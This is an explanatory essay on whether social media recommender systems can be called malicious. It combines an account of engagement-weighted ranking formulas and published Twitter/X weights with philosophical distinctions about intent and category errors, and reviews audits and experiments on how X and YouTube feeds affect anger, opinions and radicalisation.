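# Whether Recommender Systems Can Have Malicious Goals

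## Recommender systems, intent and malice explained

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, using predictions about that person. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and they also suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Critics blame them for drawing some users towards extremist material, and often say that the algorithm preys on people, wants them angry or is malicious. Whether these descriptions can be true of software depends in part on how the software works and what the words mean.

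In an invented case that resembles many complaints about recommender systems, a man in his twenties watches fitness videos. Over some months his feed adds clips about discipline and manliness, then clips that blame women and immigrants for his troubles, then clips by people who defend political violence. By the end of the year he holds extremist views. Did the system intend this result?

Radicalisation is a person's movement towards extremist beliefs or support for violence. Seeing extreme content is not the same thing, since many people watch an extreme clip and come away bored or disgusted. The story makes two claims, that the feed showed the man more and more extreme videos and that the videos changed him, and someone could establish one without the other. How often either happens on real platforms is an empirical question. Even if the whole story is true, it leaves open whether the system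 intended to radicalise him.

### How a feed chooses

Most large platforms now use predictions to order the posts in a feed, instead of putting the newest first. The process has four steps.

1. Gather candidates. A platform holds far more than anyone could scroll through, and a heavy model would take too long to run over all of it, so a quick, rough filter cuts the stock down first. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from a free-speech centre at Columbia University, puts what is left at about a few hundred items.
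2. Predict responses. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this user is to click, like, comment or share, or how long he will go on watching.
3. Score. The system combines these predictions into a single number for each item.
4. Order. The highest score goes to the top, after some adjustments. The system may spread out posts by the same person, for instance, or push down a post that another model rates as probable hate speech.

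The companies' descriptions match this closely, though they divide the steps differently. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model picks out roughly 1,000 videos, further models make predictions about them, and the system then scores and orders the top 200. X published the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In X's documentation (2026), candidate posts come either from accounts the user follows or from a retrieval model that finds posts elsewhere on the platform. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, and the final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities.

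A weighted combination is easy to write down. For a user *u* and an item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ · P₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂ · P₂(*u*, *i*) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of one kind of response, such as a like or a comment, and each *w* is the weight given to that response. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, had this form, with an adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting. Engineers set the weights by hand.

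The weights, which people choose, can change the ranking even when the predictions about the viewer stay the same. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment for video A, and an 8% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment for video B. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.33, so B comes first. If a comment counts only 2, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.18, so A comes first.

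The predictions come mostly from records of how similar users responded to similar posts, where "similar" largely means that the same people engaged with the same things. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of the videos leaves a record of their behaviour on more than half a million. Predictions for any one person are still poor. By the essay's figures, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems do better in the aggregate, at finding posts that will hold a large audience and at matching niche posts to the minority who will like them.

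The man with the fitness videos can therefore be shown a clip about manliness just because people with similar viewing histories kept watching it. No person or system needs to have classified him as a recruit. Platforms also test new kinds of material on users to see whether they are interested, so a first political clip may only be a test.

### What designers want, what the platform measures and what the model learns

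Platform operators want advertising revenue, users who are content and come back, and perhaps some civic good. These aims cannot determine which of 300 videos to show a user at a given moment, because nobody can trace the effect of that single choice on revenue or contentment years later. Engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares, is available at once for every item. It therefore becomes the main part of the objective, the quantity that engineers train or configure the system to maximize. It is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the designers care about.

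A system can do well on a proxy and still miss the target the proxy stands for. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on a video when shown it. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread because they attracted clicks. YouTube then changed its objective to expected watch time, under which a video that the viewer abandons after a minute counts for only one minute. The first objective rewarded misleading thumbnails whether or not the company wanted them.

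A recommender model learns by adjusting a large set of numbers until its predictions fit past behaviour, and the result can contain patterns that no designer put there. Some years ago, Black users of Netflix complained that the service was choosing thumbnails by race, in one case by advertising a film with a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask its customers about race. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that both sides could be right. Viewing habits reflect race to some degree, and a model that fits them can infer something close to a user's race without anyone intending it.

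The same essay also points out that very little human insight into what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking, which largely looks for patterns in behavioural data. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise helps to shape the apps' interfaces. A feed that seems tailored to a person's weak points may be based only on other people's clicks.

### Four grades of harm

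To intend an outcome is to act in order to bring it about, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. Malice is narrower, and means wanting someone else to be harmed, as an end or out of ill will. Lawyers also give "malice" wider technical senses, some of which include recklessness, but people who call an algorithm malicious usually mean the everyday sense. Four human cases illustrate the wide range between causing harm by accident and wanting it.

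- Doing harm. A careful, sober driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van. He injured the child, and he neither expected nor wanted to.
- Foreseeing harm. A baker starts his ovens and loads his vans at three in the morning. He knows that the noise wakes the family next door and is wearing them down. He would be glad if they slept through it, and he carries on.
- Intending harm as a means. A robber knocks out a night watchman to get at the safe. He has nothing against the watchman, but the plan needs him unconscious.
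- Wanting harm for its own sake. A man scratches a former colleague's car because he hates him. He gains nothing from it except the colleague's distress.

One can tell the last three cases apart by imagining that the harm does not happen. If the family next door are heavy sleepers, the baker's business runs just as well. If the blow does not knock the watchman down, the robbery may fail. If the former colleague has already sold the car and never hears about the scratch, scratching it has served no purpose. The order of the cases does not reflect how bad the result is, since the driver, who intended no harm, caused the worst injury of the four. It does not fully determine blame either, since a baker who knowingly ruins his neighbours' health may be seriously at fault.

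On this scale, the feed in the story clearly did harm if the videos really changed the man. The second grade, foresight, is harder to apply. Foresight requires a prediction of the harm, and the models described above predict clicks, comments and minutes of viewing, not what the viewer will believe next year. A company's staff, however, can make such a prediction or learn of one from news reports.

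The third grade requires that the change in the man helped to raise the objective, and that the system favoured certain videos for that reason. Many who ask about intent in machines have this thin sense in mind, in which an outcome's contribution to the objective explains the behaviour, with no claim about consciousness or feeling. Researchers have proposed formal tests for it. The fourth grade requires that the system sought the man's ruin for its own sake, or acted out of ill will towards him, and no fact about objectives obviously establishes either.

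### Category errors

Some people think it is pointless to look for the fourth grade in a recommender system because they consider it a category error to call software malicious.

The notion comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of his book *The Concept of Mind*. In Ryle's example, a foreigner visits Oxford or Cambridge, and his hosts show him the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices. He then asks where the University is. His hosts have to explain that the University is the way in which everything he has already seen is organised, not another building. He had mistakenly put the University in the same class as the Bodleian Library.

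Ryle thought the visitor's mistake was simple, because the man did not know how to use the word. He was more interested in the mistakes of people who use a concept correctly in familiar situations but misplace it when they think abstractly. In one of his examples, John Doe can be a friend, an enemy or a stranger to Richard Roe, but not to the Average Taxpayer. Anyone who calls an algorithm malicious would be making this second kind of mistake, since they know what a malicious neighbour is.

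A category error differs from an ordinary falsehood. "Two plus two is five" is false, but five is at least the right kind of thing to be the answer to a sum. "The number two is blue" is a category error because numbers are not the kind of thing that has a colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* offers a useful sign of the difference. Denying an ordinary falsehood gives a plain truth, such as "two plus two is not five", while denying a category error gives a sentence nearly as strange as the original, such as "the number two isn't blue". If "the algorithm is malicious" were merely false, then "the algorithm is harmless in its intentions" would be good news. If it is a category error, the second sentence is one too.

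Beyond such examples, the notion is hard to define. Dictionaries describe a category mistake as assigning to a thing a quality that can "properly" belong only to things of another category, but "properly" is unclear. If it means "truly", then "two is odd" becomes a category mistake, when it is just false. Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with such sentences. In the 1940s and 1950s, most followed Ryle in calling them meaningless. Others have held that they are meaningful but neither true nor false, or that they are false. W. V. Quine dismissed the charge of meaninglessness as a "spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Context matters too, since "the priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that every priest is a man, but not to others.

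So we can't conclude that a sentence makes a category error just because it sounds odd. People who say that malicious software is a category error have to explain what malice requires and why software is not the kind of thing that could have it. Ryle accepted the same burden when he argued against the doctrine, which he traced to Descartes, that a mind is a second, non-physical thing lodged in the body. Even after setting out that doctrine and giving his illustrations, he describes the error as one he has "yet to prove".

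### Three questions in one

"Is the algorithm malicious?" also combines questions about three parties. The first is whether anything in the system's objective, training or behaviour amounts to intending or wanting harm. The second is about the company, whose staff choose the objective, set the weights, see the complaints and decide whether to change anything. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, by the computer scientist Laura Edelson, compares feeds to vehicles built for different purposes and argues that business models drive designers' decisions. The third is about outsiders, such as advertisers, political operatives and recruiters, who learn how the ranking works and exploit it.

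The answers can differ, as online advertising shows. For years, online advertisements have featured pictures of earwax, toenail fungus and the like. The more likely explanation is optimisation for click-through rates, though the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes how easily the pictures suggest a devious advertiser who pays for the pleasure of disgusting millions of people. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if even one viewer in a thousand clicks on the toenail out of morbid curiosity, the advertising system records a success. It does not count the many who leave the page in disgust. Advertisers noticed which pictures drew clicks and supplied more of them.

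On the scale of harms, the advertisers reach the third grade at most. If revulsion makes people look, they use it as a means to that end, and they would switch to pleasant images that earned more clicks. The company that sells the space may foresee the disgust and tolerate it. The system that places the advertisements ranks them by clicks, which can be explained without assuming it has any aim concerning how people feel.

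The story of the fitness videos can be divided in the same way, with more at stake. Whoever uploaded the last clips may have hoped to change the man in exactly the way he changed, and may have chosen titles and opening seconds to suit the ranking. The company may have wanted him to keep watching and given little thought to what he watched. Evidence about the uploader would come from messages and the uploads themselves, while evidence about the company would come from internal documents and testimony about who knew what and when. Evidence about the system would come from its objective, its training and how its recommendations change under experiment.

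## How ranking by predicted engagement can favour extreme content

The score that ranks a feed can favour angry posts even though no part of it refers to anger. This happens when people respond to angry posts in ways that the platform's engineers have weighted heavily.

### A worked example

Take an invented platform that predicts only clicks and replies, and scores each post for each user like this:

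score = 2 × P(click) + 10 × P(reply)

A user has a 30% chance of clicking on a calm post about a new bus timetable and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 20% chance of clicking on an angry post about the timetable and a 5% chance of replying.

| Post | P(click) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61 |
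| Angry | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 |

The calm post ranks first with a reply weight of 1, and the angry post ranks first with a reply weight of 10. The order changes at a weight of 5, where both posts score 0.65.

This formula has no term for anger, politics or harm. A post asking for the best chip shop in Leeds would rank as high as the angry one if it had the same chances of a click and a reply. The angry post ranks higher because many people reply to posts that annoy them, and because somebody decided to count a reply as much as five clicks.

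The predictions also differ between users. If another user rarely argues online, her predicted chance of replying to the angry post may be 0.5%. The post then scores 0.45 for her, and the calm post ranks first. The platform therefore shows the angry post mostly to the people most likely to argue with it or cheer it on.

Real formulas have more terms, some of which lower an item's score. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, an article on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. It adds 1 times the probability of a like, 3 times that of a comment and 10 times that of a share, plus a term for the time the user will spend. It subtracts 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. These penalties apply only to what another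 model can recognise. A furious post by a real person about a real event fits none of these categories, so it keeps its full score.

### The weights that platforms have published

Facebook adopted a formula that rewarded conversation five years before Twitter made its own public. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking, which it measured with a "meaningful social interactions" score. Someone who comments on a post probably cares about it, but people also comment on posts that infuriate them, and a count of comments does not separate the two. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article about leaked documents on Facebook's ranking, concludes that the company had learned from its own research that "what was good for its bottom line was poisonous for society". This is a harsh summary of the research, and it concerns what Facebook's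 staff knew more than how the ranker worked.

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the most informative part was the weights in the engagement formula, which Twitter had to publish separately because engineers change them often and store them outside the code. No major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the ranker to find out why it had recommended a particular tweet.

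According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the first published version counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author as 75. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who found the figures, said they closely resembled Facebook's 2018 score. Twitter soon revised the weights, and Landian News, in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, gives the new reply weight as 13.5, half the old one.

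X (formerly Twitter) released new code in January 2026, and PPC Land reported that Elon Musk promised to do so again every four weeks. With the May 2026 version, the developers announced that they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (quoted by helloai in *X just open sourced its algorithm*). This describes how the model makes its predictions, which it now learns to do almost entirely from behaviour. People still choose the weights that turn those predictions into a score.

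Those weights became public in August 2026. Social Media Today lists them, based on Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson's reading of the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the same repository, has matching figures.

| Predicted action | Twitter, first version of 2023 | Twitter, revised version of 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
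| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply weight divided by like weight | 54 | 27 | 10 |

Replies count for less than they did, though a reply still counts ten times as much as a like. The largest positive weight on Social Media Today's list is now 20, for copying a post's link. The penalties are larger: −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Many people misread this after the release and repeated the claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that rare actions need large weights or they would hardly affect the score. On X, a 5% chance of a reply adds 0.25 to a post's score, and a 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.234. So a small risk of a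 report can cancel nearly everything that a provocative post gains from replies.

X also predicts the probability of a report separately for each viewer, which limits the effect of this penalty. A viewer who hates a post may well report it, and X will tend to keep similar posts away from him. But a viewer who is already half persuaded by extremist clips has no reason to report them, so his predicted probability of reporting stays close to zero and the penalty has little effect on his feed. X also runs a separate system that can hide a post or put a warning in front of it, with stricter rules for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, but only the score limits the spread of an inflammatory post that breaks no rule.

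### When behaviour is a poor guide

The misleading thumbnails on YouTube were a case of proxy failure. Engagement is prone to this because what people do can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, and second-order desires, the wants we would like to have. A man who has decided to stop arguing with strangers online but does it again satisfies a first-order desire and frustrates a second-order one, and the platform records only his replies. Brown concludes that recommender systems frustrate second-order desires because the signals they rely on contain so little information about those desires.

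People can also take the same action for opposite reasons. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, an interview study, young people described engaging with posts out of curiosity, concern or disagreement, or to support somebody, and then getting more of the same material. A comment meant to comfort a distressed stranger can look similar in the data to one from someone who enjoys the subject.

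Ranking models also score one post at a time, while people judge a feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) described a good feed in terms of its overall balance and variety, and they clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content they thought deserved priority. X's ranking model scores each candidate post without reference to the others. Later steps push down repeated posts by one author and posts that are too similar to each other, but the prediction for the next political post does not account for a user's feeling that he has had enough politics for one evening.

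In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, a language model rated how strongly each tweet expressed those values, and software reordered the feed to match. The new order was uncorrelated with that of the engagement feed. However, what people tell researchers is also a proxy. They may ask for serious news because it sounds respectable, or approve of whatever flatters their own side.

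### Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter

Before 2023, several studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but most left it unclear whether ranking was responsible. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ranked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, designed an audit of Twitter to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow.

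The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and hid them while it did so. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each author expressed, how each tweet made them feel, whether it was political, whether it attacked a political group and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the comparison tweets came from accounts each person had chosen to follow, a difference between the two sets reflects the ranking.

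The effects below are in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical tweet in the chronological feed lies from that feed's average.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
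| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking showed users angrier and more hostile tweets than they would have seen from their own choice of accounts. Users liked the selection very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen anyway. The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ranking simply found what people wanted, at least in politics. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought a company that tests whether users return would end up favouring pleasant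 content. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want would therefore remove some of the anger, but might leave them hearing mostly from people who agree with them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without narrowing the feed in this way. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected by the engagement ranking, so a platform with thousands of candidates could do better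 or worse.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants rated twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally use Twitter. The tweets were also partisan rather than extremist. Readers judged them on a scale from "far left" to "far right", and the audit did not count calls to violence. It therefore supports the claim that engagement ranking favours anger and hostility, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the ranking sends people extremist recruitment videos. The audit measured feelings a moment after each tweet, so it does not show whether they add up to a lasting change in opinion.

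### The 2026 study of X

Milli and colleagues measured only the ranking's output, so they could not tell which signal produced it. A later study suggests that replies may be the signal. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X with the values those users professed. In September and October 2024, participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The researchers then annotated the values expressed in the posts.

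Posts from the accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the more a post clashed with a user's stated values, the more likely the ranking was to amplify it in "For You". Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain this, though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions in their data, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, and replied to things they disagreed with. The ranking appeared to give more weight to replies than to likes, so users who objected to a post were shown more posts of the same kind.

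A heavy reply weight, like the one Twitter published in 2023, would produce this pattern, and so would the formula with the bus timetable. But the evidence is observational, because the researchers did not change anyone's reply weight and measure the effect on the feed. They also measured clashing values, which is close to measuring "ragebait" but not the same, since a user may reply calmly to a post they disagree with.

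The misalignment was larger for Democrats than for Republicans. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers report that it was more than four times as large, and attribute the gap to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious with 404 Media, acknowledging that X might simply have more right-wing content, which would give Democrats more to object to.

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". He said staff had known that people who replied angrily to posts were shown more like them. He added that X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

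The boost looks smaller in the published code, which raises the reply weight for original posts from 5 to 20 when two users follow each other. A stranger's provocative post keeps its weight of 5 but ranks lower, because posts by friends whom the user is likely to answer now rank above it. If the change did what Bier claims, it is good evidence for the mechanism, since changing one weight changed how much anger people saw without any model having to detect anger. The order-of-magnitude figure is Bier's own, and the study's 2024 data cannot confirm or contradict it because they predate the change.

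### Creators respond to the ranking

People also write posts with the ranking in mind, and the published weights make this easier. After listing X's weights, Social Media Today advised brands that the best way to reach more people is to write posts that others will copy and share. It added that divisive comments still get responses but are risky, because accounts that users report or block lose reach. *x-algo*, a software toolkit built from X's May 2026 release, scores a user's draft posts and suggests improvements.

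Writers can learn what a feed rewards without reading its code, however. A local councillor might post thoughtfully about planning rules for a year and reach a few hundred people, then lose her temper with a developer one evening and reach forty thousand. She does not have to be cynical to learn that anger reaches more people, and if she does not learn it, some rival will. A feed can come to reward anger across a whole population of writers while each of them believes he is only saying what people want to hear.

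Some evidence suggests that political posts have become angrier. Social Media Today's *Harvard study documents the rise in divisive posts on X* describes an analysis of about 3 million posts by 1.4 million users between 2013 and 2025. The share of citizens' posts on policy issues that expressed anger rose from 20% to 50%, and angry posts were reposted at much higher rates than neutral or positive ones. This is consistent with writers adapting to ranking, but it does not show that ranking caused the rise. The share began rising sharply after the 2016 presidential election, which gave people other reasons to be angry.

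If writers do adapt to ranking, the audit by Milli and colleagues probably understates its effect. Their comparison feed contained recent tweets by people who had been posting on a ranked platform for years, so it may already have contained some of the anger that ranking encourages. Users also tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, which would make the audit understate the effect further.

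### How much the mechanism explains

A formula of this kind could recommend an angry clip about immigrants to the man who watches fitness videos, even if nobody wanted him to be angry. A clip about knee injuries would have ranked just as high if it had drawn the same responses from viewers like him.

It is harder to say whether a recommender system intends a user's anger in the moment than whether it intends their later beliefs. Anger often leads people to reply to a post, so making a user angry can increase the system's reward. The model doesn't have to represent anger to do this, because it can predict replies directly from past replies. One could still argue that the system uses anger as a means, since there would be fewer replies without it. Whether that counts as even a thin kind of intent depends on whether a means has to play a part in how the system chooses posts, or only has to be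 one of the causes of the reward.

The formula does not explain why his feed grew steadily more extreme. It scores each post on his likely response to that post, and gives no credit for making him more receptive to later ones. The feedback already described could cause a drift, in which he replies to one harsh clip and gets slightly harsher ones because people who replied to the first also replied to those. But the same feedback could as easily settle on one kind of content, or shift to an unrelated subject such as motorcycles. A steady increase needs some further cause, perhaps the supply of videos, the man himself, or a system trained to optimise for his future engagement as well as his next click.

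It also does not explain why a company would keep a weight after its staff had learned what the weight did, as Bier says X's staff had. And it does not show whether the clips change what he believes.

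## What feeds do to people's views, as measured

A recommender system cannot have radicalised people maliciously unless it had some part in radicalising them. Researchers have studied this for years and seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure four different things:

- what the system recommends
- what people watch or read
- what people then believe
- whether people radicalise.

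A system can recommend a video that nobody watches. People's political opinions can also change without moving towards extremism, as when somebody starts to care more about immigration than about schools.

### Switching X's feed on and off

The strongest evidence on beliefs comes from X. In 2023 its users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and the algorithmic "For you" feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) reports an experiment that used this setting without the company's cooperation.

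The polling firm YouGov recruited and surveyed active American users of X. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the second survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one.

This gave the researchers two experiments. Among people who had used the chronological feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

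| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news, combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

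An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky.

Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one, did not change in either direction, and neither did the party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the study that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

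A browser extension recorded the contents of both feeds. The algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a later audit with a similar result. Researchers ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them.

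The algorithm also changed whom people followed. At the end, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues then calculated what each group would see in a chronological feed, and found that posts by conservative accounts would be 60% more common for people who had used the algorithm. People who turned the algorithm off at that point would therefore have kept seeing those posts.

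Switching the algorithm off did not change people's opinions, possibly because those users had already followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them and kept following them. However, no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers infer the lasting effect from the lists of followed accounts and the contrast between groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might account for some of it.

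The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. These views are all common in mainstream American politics. The experiment shows that a feed can persuade people, but it did not test whether a feed can radicalise them.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms that linked content to attitudes also found no effect.

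The Meta researchers tested only what happens when ranking stops, so these results don't prove that ranking has no political influence. The X experiment had the same result when ranking stopped. Meta's users, like X's, may have kept the accounts and groups that years of ranking had brought them, but nobody has tested this explanation on Facebook. A simpler explanation is that the platforms differ, since X carries a great deal of politics and its ranking in 2023 leaned in one direction.

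Stronger interventions have affected polarisation. People who left Facebook for a time in 2018 became less polarised. In another experiment, also run without X's help, researchers moved posts hostile to the other party up or down people's feeds, and this changed affective polarisation. The lack of such a change in the seven-week experiment therefore does not show that feeds cannot cause one.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

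The popular claim about YouTube is that it leads viewers down a "rabbit hole". Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this from a "filter bubble", in which a system keeps recommending material similar to what the viewer has already watched. In a rabbit hole, the material also becomes more extreme over time.

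Many researchers test this with sock puppets, automated accounts that act like viewers and record what the platform recommends. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 of them. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. It then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

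To place a video on the political scale, the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had shared it. They counted the well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) that those users followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L),

which runs from −1 for very left to +1 for very right.

The results are stronger evidence for a filter bubble than for a rabbit hole. The top recommendation on the homepage was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and a very-left video for 58.0% of the very-left ones. Along the trail of recommendations, the average slant of the matching videos moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. The three groups between these extremes showed no detectable increase.

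Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of channels that earlier researchers had marked as problematic. The share from these channels grew along the trail, most of all for very-right accounts, but never exceeded 2.5%. Even so, 40% of the very-right accounts came across at least one such channel, which is consistent with a 2.5% chance at each of 20 steps. The lists include QAnon and white-identity channels, but also channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so an account that came across a "problematic" channel had not necessarily come across an extremist one.

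Earlier work often seemed to implicate YouTube more strongly. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, found that six of the seven studies that examined extremist content implicated the recommender system in pathways towards it. One of the best-known studies followed nearly 6 million commenters and found that people who commented on moderately radical channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones. Liu and colleagues point out that this method cannot separate the algorithm's influence from users' own preferences. The study also found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to alt-right channels.

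Haroon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to method. An account with no viewing history receives recommendations meant for a newcomer, and the records of real viewers mix what the algorithm offered with what they chose. Test accounts with a viewing history are a compromise between the two. But the newest YouTube audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), uses blank accounts to study the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each account started from a random video in YouTube's national news section, let autoplay choose four more and recorded the recommendations beside each video. This method can show what YouTube offers newcomers, but not what it offers someone who has watched harsh political clips for a year.

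Studies that track real people's browsing suggest that viewers themselves play a larger role. In one, people often reached political videos through links on other websites. In another, those who watched extremist channels tended to subscribe to them already and to hold more hostile attitudes towards women. Liu and colleagues add that a recommendation may still have introduced these viewers to the channels.

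Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) come closest to measuring radicalisation itself. For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, they surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube viewing histories for the months between. One question was whether they would keep supporting an organisation that fought for their beliefs about abortion even if it sometimes used violence.

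The researchers classed people as "more extreme" if their score on an issue rose by more than about 1.45 points on a seven-point scale. They excluded people with fewer than 50 recorded videos, then compared 52 people in this group with 286 whose views had stayed roughly the same. Over the year, the videos the 52 watched contained 6.8% more language expressing anger and 13% more expressing grievance.

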